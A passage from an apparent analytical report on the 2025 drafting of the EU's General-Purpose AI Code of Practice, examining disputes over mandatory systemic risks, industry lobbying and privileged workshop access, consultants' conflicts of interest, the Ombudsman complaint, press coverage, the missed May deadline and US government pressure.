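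The signatories told Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" for the providers of the most powerful models. They said this was never intended in the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed the law. They wrote that narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic" and created legal uncertainty, and cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of a subject. They said Virkkunen should reject the Code if necessary.

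The word "suddenly" was accurate for discrimination but not for privacy. Bertuzzi's summary was similarly inaccurate in describing the hierarchy of risks as new in the third draft, because the chairs had separated mandatory risks from the rest since November.

The constitutional argument is weaker than it sounds. A voluntary code cannot change the Act, and the chairs wrote in the preamble that a gap in the Code does not release anyone from the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the Commission planned to focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the Code, so a company could expect few questions about any risk the Code let it skip.

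The day after the letter, Benifei told Meyer that the political climate might have something to do with the softening. Meyer's headline gave pleasing Donald Trump as the motive, but that claim does not appear in the letter, which referred only to "the current geopolitical situation".

### What the Act means by systemic risk

The legal dispute was over a few words in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to interests such as fundamental rights.

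The chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to these capabilities. On this reading, a harm belongs on the list only if it is serious, widespread and caused by what the most advanced models can do. Help with building a biological weapon is an obvious candidate because a weak model cannot give much, but biased output seems a poor one because weak models produce plenty of it.

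The negotiators replied that the chairs had confused two separate steps. They argued that a model's capability or reach decides whether it falls under the stricter rules, and that its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk the law mentions, without "further narrowing". They compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks because of their size alone. They also cited the AI Act's Recital 110, whose examples of systemic risk include harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

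The Act gives their reading some support. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. If only risks specific to top capabilities count, the provider of such a model could be required to assess systemic risks when there are none to assess, which the legislators can hardly have wanted.

The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is a problem for the signatories because it appears in the definition of the risk as well as in the rules on which models qualify. Their letter quotes other parts of the definition but omits this phrase. The signatories had agreed the wording and could speak with authority about what they had meant, but a court would start with the text.

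The chairs' reading doesn't settle the matter in their favour, though. In December they had published their criteria for selecting the five mandatory risks. The first was whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination met it. The definition in the Act had not changed by March, and the chairs did not explain why discrimination now failed the same test. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also offered evidence that it should pass, citing research in which larger language models were better at understanding African-American English but more prejudiced against people who use it. One finding about one dialect can't show that discrimination as a whole meets the test, but it does show that bias need not fade as models improve.

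### Whether other laws fill the gap

The chairs' other reason was that the demoted risks, though serious, were better dealt with by the rest of the AI Act, by data-protection law, and by the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which regulate large platforms. This is an argument about who should do the work, and it fits badly with Article 55, which tells providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and has no exception for risks that another law also covers. CDT went through the laws one at a time:

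- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, the finished products, rather than to models. A company can build a product on a powerful model without the product falling into any regulated category. When it does count as high-risk, the company that makes it has to deal only with risks it can reduce through its own design, and it cannot redesign someone else's model.
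- The General Data Protection Regulation does apply to much of what model developers do, but European data-protection authorities had left open, case by case, which models it covers and what their developers must do.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model developer that runs no such service escapes it.
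- The Digital Markets Act binds designated "gatekeepers", and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The argument is weakest on privacy, where a strong law already exists and the complaint is that it is unclear. It is strongest on discrimination, because the model developer could test for bias but the product maker is responsible for it. CDT pointed out that the Code would widen this gap, because developers would document their measures for detecting bias in training data but would not have to share that part of the documentation with the companies building on their models.

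CDT also pointed out that removing a risk from the mandatory list affects other safeguards. Outside assessors examine only the risks that the provider has identified, so the stronger rule on outside evaluation does not cover a risk the provider passed over. Neither does the new duty to set out in advance when a company would halt development or release. CDT thought that duty valuable and regretted that it would not cover fundamental rights.

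CDT made mistakes too. It claimed that the chairs had omitted environmental risk altogether, although "risk to the environment" is on the list of other risks. It also understated its own case by describing the earlier publication rule as mere encouragement, when the chairs called it a requirement.

### Campaigners and the exit of Reporters Without Borders

A coalition of campaigners followed the legislators with a letter to Virkkunen. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* and 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) are copies of it. The 16 signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, the European Writers' Council and several academics. They objected that the Code now treated the protection of children from sexual abuse material as optional. The item's place on the list had not changed since December, but the wording around it had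 become looser.

According to the letter, the chairs' explainer justified the list partly by the wish to make compliance "as easy as possible" through a kind of framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories examined the frameworks the explainer referred to, from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found only one that meaningfully addressed human rights and child abuse content. The code's mandatory risks therefore followed, at least in part, what the regulated companies had already chosen to address. This is better evidence of capture than most of what the press reported that month, but it isn't proof. The chairs may have copied existing practice because it worked and because companies had to be willing to sign the code.

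The signatories feared exactly that. They wrote that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", but did not say who was applying the pressure.

On 2 April Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, announced that it was leaving the drafting. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* quoted its reasons as "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". The drafts support much of the first complaint. In November the mandatory entry on manipulation included disinformation and loss of trust in the media. The December draft removed both, and by March false content and freedom of expression appeared only on the list of other risks.

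The second reason, industry influence, is harder to assess. Reporters Without Borders took part in the drafting, so its judgement counts for more than an outsider's, but participants could not attend the provider workshops, where that influence would have been easiest to see. Eunews presented the withdrawal as a second warning sign after the legislators' letter. The legislators and Reporters Without Borders made some of the same criticisms of the text, but only Reporters Without Borders blamed the industry.

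Other organisations reached similar verdicts. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights group that works with video, thought the chairs had weakened safeguards "to no clear purpose" and worried about people's ability to detect AI-made content. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the four working groups, complained that providers had to disclose only their "contact details". That was true of public disclosure, but signatories still had to give product makers information about the model and, when the AI Office asked, give it the parts of the documentation it strictly needed for its work.

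An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press called the list of optional risks "shockingly broad". Its author also reported that, at a discussion held under the Chatham House Rule, one participant had described the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. If the speaker had a hand in the drafting, as the piece implied, this would point to a political motive for the cuts. No one can check this, because the speaker is anonymous under the rule.

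### Rightsholders

Authors, publishers and news organisations objected separately to the draft's treatment of copyright. On 26 March the European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA, 2025) warned of vague language and reduced obligations. It complained, accurately, that companies no longer had to publish their copyright policies, although the December draft had required them to publish only a summary. It was also right that the measure against pirate sites had become narrower.

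EANA also objected to relying on robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers to stay away from a website. News agencies sell their stories to newspapers and broadcasters, who publish them on websites the agencies do not control, so the agencies cannot write the file themselves. EANA therefore considered the technical solutions on offer unsuitable for its members. This is a serious practical problem, but it had existed in every draft. As a partial answer, the chairs proposed that signatories make best efforts to obey other machine-readable signals, including information attached to the work itself, once the various sides had agreed on them. How much this helps news agencies depends largely on how long that agreement takes.

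Two days later a broader coalition of journalists, publishers and the film and music industries called the draft "fundamentally flawed", a phrase Meyer (2025) quoted in the headline *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*. Meyer had now covered two groups' attacks on the draft within a week, one over fundamental rights and the other over copyright. The groups had little in common except their opposition to the draft, and rightsholders had a commercial interest in strict rules, just as AI companies had one in loose rules.

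### The companies still objected

The companies were still unhappy. Slaughter and May quoted industry bodies as saying that "serious issues remain" with copyright, transparency and outside assessment. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), an essay published on 8 April on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog, argued that the coming Code threatened to undermine the AI Act by going too far. Companies that ask for more than they expect to get will complain whatever the outcome, so their dissatisfaction is poor evidence that the chairs had held firm. However, the text confirms that the companies had lost ground on outside assessment.

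The companies did not all want the same thing. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing open models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act*. It praised the plan for regular updates but objected to the mandatory risk list. It argued that having to assess those risks systematically would "exclude smaller actors and researchers" from developing the technology, and it wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns.

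This complicates any simple account of industry capture. The largest developers had already built frameworks to manage the four remaining risks, so the list gave them an advantage over smaller rivals that had not. That advantage does not show that anyone lobbied for it, and Hugging Face had objected to the list since the first draft, when it was longer.

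## April to June 2025: the investigation into company access and the consultants

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the Brussels group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, came out on 30 April 2025, two days before the Act's deadline for a finished code. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They alleged that the largest technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to get a much weaker text. Critics had made similar charges since March, but the groups added interviews with people inside the process and extracts from the companies' lobbying papers. They also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the drafting, a subject most coverage had ignored.

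### The groups' sources

Six people spoke to the groups on the record: Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain; Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression; Nicole Pfister Fetz and Nina George of the European Writers' Council; Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute; and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa. Others spoke anonymously. The groups did not quote interviews with any chair or company employee. They took the companies' views from confidential papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta, and from Google's comments to the Commission at a private meeting in January. The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the groups' questions by publication.

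Participants were well placed to describe how the meetings were run, but they were also parties to the dispute. ARTICLE 19 and the European Writers' Council had signed the campaigners' letter to Virkkunen in March. On 30 April the council promoted the investigation's findings on its website in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), which disclosed that Pfister Fetz and George had talked to the investigators. Readers of the letter, the investigation and the council's statement could easily have mistaken one complaint for three separate ones.

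### Inside and outside the provider workshops

The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the drafting, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, but invited only the model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. About 350 organisations were left out of these meetings. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of the reported list of invitees, so the list had just over 30 names. It included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and European developers such as Mistral AI.

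The AI Office had announced the workshops before the first one took place, so none of this was secret. The investigation's new claims were about the safeguards for everyone else, starting with the minutes the AI Office had promised. In December 2024 officials wrote in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that they had taken minutes, which "will be shared with all plenary participants". According to the groups' sources, participants never received them.

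If the sources were right, this was the investigation's most damaging finding about the process, since the AI Office had mainly relied on the minutes to answer worries about closed meetings. Hundreds of people could have confirmed or denied it. Publishing such records was feasible. For a later code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission's *First working groups convened* provides the working groups' minutes and a list of participants for download. But those meetings were open, and the Commission may have considered company workshops more sensitive.

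The schedule gave the companies a further advantage, which the groups did not mention. The European Commission's timeline shows a fourth round of provider workshops by the end of March 2025. In January the working groups were due to meet from the 13th to the 17th, written comments closed on the 15th, and the provider workshops followed in the week of the 20th. The companies could therefore hear everyone's objections in the working groups and respond in private after the comment period had ended. The copyright working group was due to meet two days after the deadline, too late for rightsholders to use what they learned there in their written comments. In March the provider workshops again came a week after the working groups, but written comments stayed open until the 30th.

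Participants in working-group meetings had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an app for running question sessions, and others voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources said that it sometimes "side-stepped" controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. They could respond to speakers only with emojis, van der Geest said.

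Voting on questions does not obviously favour companies, since campaigners and rightsholders far outnumbered them. Despite the complaint that participants could not speak, some evidently did, though only by appointment. The Commission said in December that participants could give "verbal feedback", and the groups themselves mentioned speaking slots, complaining that the deadline to apply sometimes passed before they had received the document under discussion. With several hundred people online, an organiser has to limit who speaks. Companies faced the same limits in the working groups, but they also had a smaller meeting where, the Commission said, they could "discuss directly" with the chairs.

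Small organisations had other difficulties. Many campaign groups had one or two people following the whole process. Pfister Fetz asked for a full list of individual participants, did not get one, and wrote down the names on the screen to look up possible allies afterwards. In a private complaint to Virkkunen, the Writers' Council called the procedure "rushed".

Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. At that point, van der Geest said, the organisers told them that "only minor changes" were still possible. This was probably the clearest inequality, because the companies had been meeting the chairs since before the first draft, when nothing was settled.

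### "The same channels"

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), published in Euronews, quoted the response of Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had been equally able to contribute, "through the same channels". The Commission had contradicted this when it announced the first workshop, writing that providers would have the workshop discussions "in addition to" the working groups open to everyone.

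Regnier would have done better to acknowledge the extra channel and defend it by pointing to the larger role the Act gives providers. Farrell came close to this when he said that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given the companies direct access. The groups published his view but did not respond to it.

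Google complained that the companies had too little influence. At the January meeting with the Commission, it said that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Two lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini had made the same case in November 2024, in an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They calculated that providers were about 4% of the participants, and noted that providers had only one group through which to deal with the chairs. They argued that the Act entitled the companies to a more prominent role, and that a code written without their practical knowledge might not work.

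The groups replied that only "a superficial reading" could support Google's complaint. The complaint was accurate about the number of participants, which matters where participants vote on questions. But the chairs did not write the text by counting votes. For a company with a few specific objections, an hour with the chairs is probably more useful than another hundred allies in an online meeting where participants are muted.

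Civil society groups were also divided. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some organisations accused the AI Office of favouring American companies, while others praised the openness of the process but found its pace and technical detail a barrier. Both would have burdened small organisations even without any provider workshops.

The evidence supports the first claim within "industry capture", that access was unequal. The Commission itself announced the extra meetings, and participants described in detail how little the other channels offered. Without the minutes, it is harder to tell how much the companies gained from the meetings.

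### What the companies asked for

The claim that the companies caused the text to be weakened rested mainly on lobbying papers. Google and Microsoft had used identical words in papers to national governments to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The chairs made that change in March. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two rivals had coordinated "on minute details of the Code".

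The companies probably had coordinated their comments, and had done so openly as far as the recipients were concerned. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* presents "shared feedback" on the second draft from several unnamed providers. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, records that Google sent the paper to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft. Two phrases that the investigators attributed to Google and Microsoft, about having to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and reversing the burden of proof "in relation to copyright law", also appear in the joint paper. If Microsoft was among the companies that endorsed it, the identical wording has an ordinary explanation, since companies, like campaigners, write joint submissions.

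The passage on discrimination also complicates the charge. The companies wrote that they were responding to "open questions raised by the Chairs" on the feedback form for the second draft, and that they agreed with a suggestion there to remove the item. If they described the form correctly, the chairs had raised the possibility of removing it before this paper reached the German government. The companies may have prompted the question earlier, in comments on the first draft or in a workshop, but the investigation includes no evidence of that.

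The companies gave three reasons: discrimination was not specific to the most advanced capabilities, depended heavily on how someone used the model, and was difficult to measure in the model itself. In March, the chairs had relied on the first reason and on a point about other laws that the companies did not make in this passage. The change also suited Google. The campaigners pointed out in their letter, published by CDT (2025), that the safety frameworks of Google and Meta already omitted bias and discrimination, so a mandatory assessment would have meant new work.

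The companies made many other requests in the joint paper, so it can be used for a broader test than the investigators attempted. The table compares eight of their requests with the third draft.

| Request in the joint paper | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Take discrimination off the mandatory list | Moved to the list of other risks |
| Delete the checks on datasets from third parties | Kept, but narrowed to whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
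| Drop the measure on overfitting | Replaced by reasonable efforts against memorising works |
| Delete checks on whether a company follows its safety framework, and make the remaining checks annual | Both granted, with updates to the safety report added |
| Cut back publication duties that exceed the Act | Publication only where needed to assess and reduce risk |
| Make outside assessment optional | Required for every identified risk, with exceptions |
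| Ask for "reasonable" instead of "best" efforts on opt-out signals | "Best efforts" kept |
| Reconsider the contact point for copyright complaints | Kept, and small companies lost an exemption |

The companies got all or part of the first five and lost the last three. Outside assessment was a serious defeat for them, because the joint paper had objected to mandatory outside involvement on its opening page and called the deeper kinds of access for outside testers "a red line". Corporate Europe Observatory did not mention that the chairs had strengthened this rule, and described a general shift in which "obligations changed to encouragements".

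The groups also misread one of their copyright examples. They wrote that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model had become a promise to make reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. These were separate measures, and the third draft kept the ban for all but open-source models.

They missed a better example, the checks on safety frameworks. Another provider's paper in the German register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, proposed replacing half-yearly reports on these checks with updates when a model's risk profile changed substantially. In March the chairs made a similar change to one of the two checks, after complaints, particularly from providers. The paper also shares whole sentences with the joint submission, so an official who received both might have mistaken one argument for two separate ones.

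None of these papers shows that the provider workshops produced the changes. The companies also made their case in writing, as any participant could, and through national governments, which sit on the AI Board that would assess the Code. Google Germany registered six papers, one of them 102 pages long, that it sent to three federal ministries and members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025. In a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* for the finance ministry, Google described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". A finance official could easily have concluded from this that campaigners, rather than independent experts, were writing the rules. The business federation BusinessEurope took its case to the Swedish government, calling copyright the "make or break" chapter.

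The investigation also contains two explanations for the concessions that don't depend on the workshops. An anonymous campaigner said the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". That gives the companies influence even without a meeting. The other explanation is political. At the Paris summit in February, a week after Meta and Google publicly attacked the second draft, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The AI Office, which organised the chairs' work, was not independent of her, although the chairs were.

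Companies probably influenced several passages, most clearly the paperwork requirements. The investigators did not publish enough evidence to establish their stronger claim, that privileged access had weakened the Code as a whole. They would have had to show that the chairs heard something in the closed meetings that they did not hear elsewhere, and that it changed their minds.

### The consultancy contract

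The AI Office's use of consultants was public knowledge long before the investigation. Four weeks before the call for participants, MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2 July 2024) reported that outside contractors would manage the drafting. In November, the Wilson Sonsini lawyers who wanted a larger role for companies warned that it would be "problematic" if consultants sifted submissions and drew conclusions from them.

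The contract went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, under a 2022 framework contract. According to people who dealt with them, the contractors handled communications and stakeholder management, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This last task was close to what the lawyers had feared. Wavestone would not describe its work, citing client privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera and CEPS did not reply.

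An earlier report had stated that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no model providers among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory found ties of other kinds:

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. It also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
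- **Intellera** had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which described itself as "a key partner" to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can join its task forces and contribute to its research priorities.

The groups wrote that the consultants could hardly be expected to advise the Commission against "their own clients". But most of the ties they documented were not client relationships. When Wavestone installs Copilot for a French company, that company is the client and Microsoft is the supplier. The earlier statement about Wavestone's clients may therefore have been literally true, but Wavestone still had a commercial reason to want Microsoft's products to do well. Its compliance business also gives it a reason to favour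 demanding rules, since they create work for advisers.

EU law does not forbid the Commission from hiring a firm with an interest in the subject. The Financial Regulation, which governs EU spending, requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interest "can affect or risk" independent and impartial performance of the contract. The framework contract required contractors to prevent conflicts of interest, and the request for bids asked them to declare any. The AI Office applied a stricter test to the chairs. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes them as selected partly for the "absence of financial interests". According to the sources, the chairs wrote the Code with the help of summaries by firms that would probably have failed this test.

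Demmke, who has co-written a report for the European Parliament on conflict-of-interest policies, was more cautious than the groups that interviewed him. He said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that ties to companies do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict. He thought these ties could compromise the contractors, and that the arrangement was "not illegal" but might be politically and democratically problematic. The important questions for him, which nobody has publicly answered, were whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had accepted or checked the declaration.

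The harm a contractor could do depends on its work. Booking meetings gives it almost no influence over the text, but summarising hundreds of submissions gives it some, because a summary can make a common objection look marginal. The groups offered no example of a slanted summary, and the chairs may well have read the important submissions themselves. But the groups did show a risk that the Commission should have dealt with openly.

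### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 4 June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's Euronews article *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that the complaint accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in rules for general-purpose AI. The groups argued that the Commission should reject a contract when the consultancy has "a vested commercial interest".

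This rule is stricter than the one in the Financial Regulation, which depends on whether the interest could affect the work. The tender documents Kroet quoted similarly rule out conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". The groups did have a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market they were advising on. But to succeed, they would probably have had to show that a commercial interest could distort the work of summarising comments.

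No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. In 2026 The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed Anjinho's three open inquiries into AI, and none concerned the consultants. One also began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, but there Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission how it monitors the writing of technical standards for AI. Another came from a member of the European Parliament and is about possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

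### How the press relayed the findings

Euronews did the most visible original reporting on the April investigation. Kroet obtained the Commission's denial, which the groups had failed to get, and added it to the article after publication. The article also cited an email from the AI Office about the delayed timetable. But Kroet did not mention that the Commission itself had announced the separate workshops, which would have shown readers that the denial was wrong.

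The article also left out the missing minutes, the identical lobbying text and the consultants, which were the investigation's most original material. It mainly reported that companies had attended workshops from which others were absent. The passage Kroet quoted from the groups was also less exact than the investigation. Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 15 American companies on a reported list of invitees, but the passage said that the workshops "included" them. The passage also reduced everyone else's part to "emoji-based upvoting" of questions and comments on Slido. This combined the votes on Slido with the emoji reactions to speakers, and omitted the speaking slots and the written comments.

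Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* attributed the allegation to the groups in its headline and first sentence, then called their conclusions "clear" and quoted them. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* went further by saying in its opening sentence that the investigation had "revealed" disproportionate influence, though its headline reported only an accusation. That wording treats the hardest claim to prove as established.

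In June the press reported the groups' plan to complain to the Ombudsman before they had filed anything. *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), published on 3 June by Table.Media, a German publisher of specialist briefings, opened with the plan and added the groups' statement that the Commission had not answered follow-up questions from their investigation. Kroet's Euronews report also described a complaint "to be filed" that day. Its headline called the consultants "conflicted" and attributed this to the Ombudsman complaint only at the end. Kroet set out the alleged ties and the tender clause, but included neither Demmke's caution about them nor any response from Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS.

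## May to July 2025: the missed deadline and the drafts shown first to companies

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the date set in the AI Act. The legislators had chosen 2 May so that providers could "demonstrate compliance on time", according to Recital 179, which Szczepanski (2025) quoted in *AI Act* for the French outlet Electron Libre. Most participants had 23 days to read the text before the duties began on 2 August, instead of three months. Some AI companies had longer because, according to MLex, they received a revised draft in June and an invitation to see the final version on 2 July.

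Missing the May deadline carried no penalty, because the Commission could impose common rules only if there was still no adequate code on 2 August.

### How the expected date moved

The Commission had left itself some room. In a timetable posted in March, the European Commission planned to present and publish the final version "from May 2025". The press then reported these dates:

- **Second half of April:** The Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose AI and wrote there that it expected to publish both the guidelines and the Code in May or June.
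- **26 April:** For Bloomberg, Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, still expected the final version in May. Within days, Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* warned of a possible postponement.
- **30 April:** In Euronews, Kroet quoted an email in which the AI Office had told participants to expect the text "ahead of August 2025". Two days earlier the Commission had declined to comment on whether it would meet the deadline.
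- **2 May:** For MLex, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, reported that companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft might have to wait a couple more months.
- **Early May:** Stieffatre, in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*, cited "several sources" for a date before August and noted that the Commission had not told participants the exact day.
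- **8 May:** An unnamed AI Office official, interviewed by Kroet, in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, repeated that the plan was to finish before 2 August.
- **12 May:** Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, promised the Code "before the summer", which Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, explained as July.
- **10 June:** MLex narrowed this to the first week of July in Bertuzzi (2025), *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*, without naming a source.
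- **3 July:** A Commission spokesperson promised the Code "in the coming days", according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025).
- **9 July:** Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, expected it as early as the next day, and was right.

From the end of April, officials consistently said the Code would be ready before August, and it was. MLex reported most of the more precise dates. Only *AI Act from timelines to tensions* (2025), by the law firm Bird & Bird, said the Code was tentatively expected after the summer recess, when the duties would already apply.

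### Why it was late

The AI Office explained the delay to participants but not to the public. Slaughter and May noted in May that they had found no official statement and had to rely on press reports. The legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) quoted the message to participants, in which the AI Office attributed the extension to "prioritising extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)" and to giving people four weeks to answer the consultation on the guidelines. The official who spoke to Euronews on 8 May also mentioned requests to keep the consultations open longer.

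Some participants and governments did want more work on the text. The publishers' association STM had joined other rightsholders in objecting to the March draft, and its *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that Spain, among other governments, wanted a comprehensive revision before adoption. But the phrase "extended feedback cycles" suggests that participants would get another chance to comment, and there is little sign that they did, apart from the campaigners' one late workshop. In May, STM was still waiting to hear when it could next comment formally. In June, its *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content* told members that updates "remain limited" and that rightsholders were urging the Commission to be more transparent. The guidelines don't explain much of the delay either, because the consultation on them closed on 22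 May, seven weeks before the Code came out.

MLex reported on 2 May, and again ten days later, that the Code was delayed because the Commission wanted to align it with the guidelines and secure the support of the major AI companies amid pressure from the US government.

Aligning the Code with the guidelines was a sensible reason for the delay, because the guidelines would settle what counts as a general-purpose AI model, who counts as its provider and what signing the Code would mean. Yet the Commission published the Code without them. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI Code of Practice Finalised* (2025), which drew on MLex's reporting, the guidelines and the template for summaries of training data had been meant to appear alongside the Code, but both were still under internal review. This doesn't disprove the explanation, since officials could have aligned the Code with unfinished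 guidelines, but it does show that the Commission was willing to publish the Code before everything was ready.

The wish for signatures fits better with what the AI Office did in June and July, when it held talks with individual companies and organised a workshop on the benefits of signing. Interviewed for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Bertuzzi explained that Brussels had come to see Europe as lagging in AI, and that the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not obstruct innovation, which companies would best prove by signing the Code. Benifei saw a danger in this. Politico's *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quoted him as insisting that the Code must not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy".

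However, the talks show how the AI Office used the extra weeks, but they do not establish why it missed the deadline. It might have missed the deadline for other reasons and then used the time for the talks.

In Agence Europe, Stieffatre presented the postponement in the context of familiar criticism from companies, campaigners and legislators. That context is accurate but doesn't explain much about the delay, since earlier drafts had also drawn objections from opposing camps. Stieffatre also reported that several experts involved in the drafting believed "some kind of common ground is in sight".

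Others blamed their opponents for the delay. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, told Politico that debates beyond the Act's agreed scope had taken "months", including debate over a proposal that legislators had explicitly rejected. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed the delay partly to mounting criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Uuk had also blamed the industry when the third draft was late.

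A less political explanation is that the timetable was too short. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 January, and the chairs took 55 days to produce the third. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, so at the same pace the final text would have appeared around 24 May. On this estimate, the short timetable explains about three weeks of the delay, and the other six or seven need a political explanation. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Act's deadlines were unrealistic and that the Commission was struggling to keep up. The Commission had been looking for a manager for its AI safety unit for almost a year.

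### The letter from the US Mission

The American pressure that MLex mentioned came partly in a letter that the US Mission to the EU sent to the Commission and several European governments. Agence Europe credited Bloomberg with revealing the letter, and Stratfor's *EU, U.S.: White House Pressures Europe To Abandon AI Code of Conduct* (2025) dated Bloomberg's report to 25 April. MLex published its own account that afternoon, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Regnier, speaking for the Commission, confirmed to Bloomberg that it had received the letter.

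Reports differed on what the Americans had asked for. Bertuzzi and Whitford reported that the Americans did not want the Commission to adopt the Code in its current form. Volpicelli and colleagues reported something similar in their text, but according to their headline the administration wanted Europe to "ditch" the rulebook. Agence Europe reported that the Mission insisted on the Code's withdrawal. A later version of Volpicelli and colleagues' story, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), added an anonymous source's claim that the letter had asked the EU to suspend the phasing-in of the whole AI Act until it had dealt with American concerns.

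Haeck, whose newspaper obtained the letter, described it as feedback on the third draft that repeated many complaints from technology companies. The Mission wrote that the draft had "flaws", that several elements "are not found in the AI Act", and that the Code should "better enable AI innovation". STM gave an even milder summary, in which the Mission acknowledged improvements and wanted more flexibility, less prescription and better protection for trade secrets.

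A list of objections could help explain the delay, because the chairs could respond to it by redrafting, which takes time. Redrafting could not have satisfied a demand for withdrawal. Politico's quotations read more like a list of objections, though they don't rule out the request to suspend the Act.

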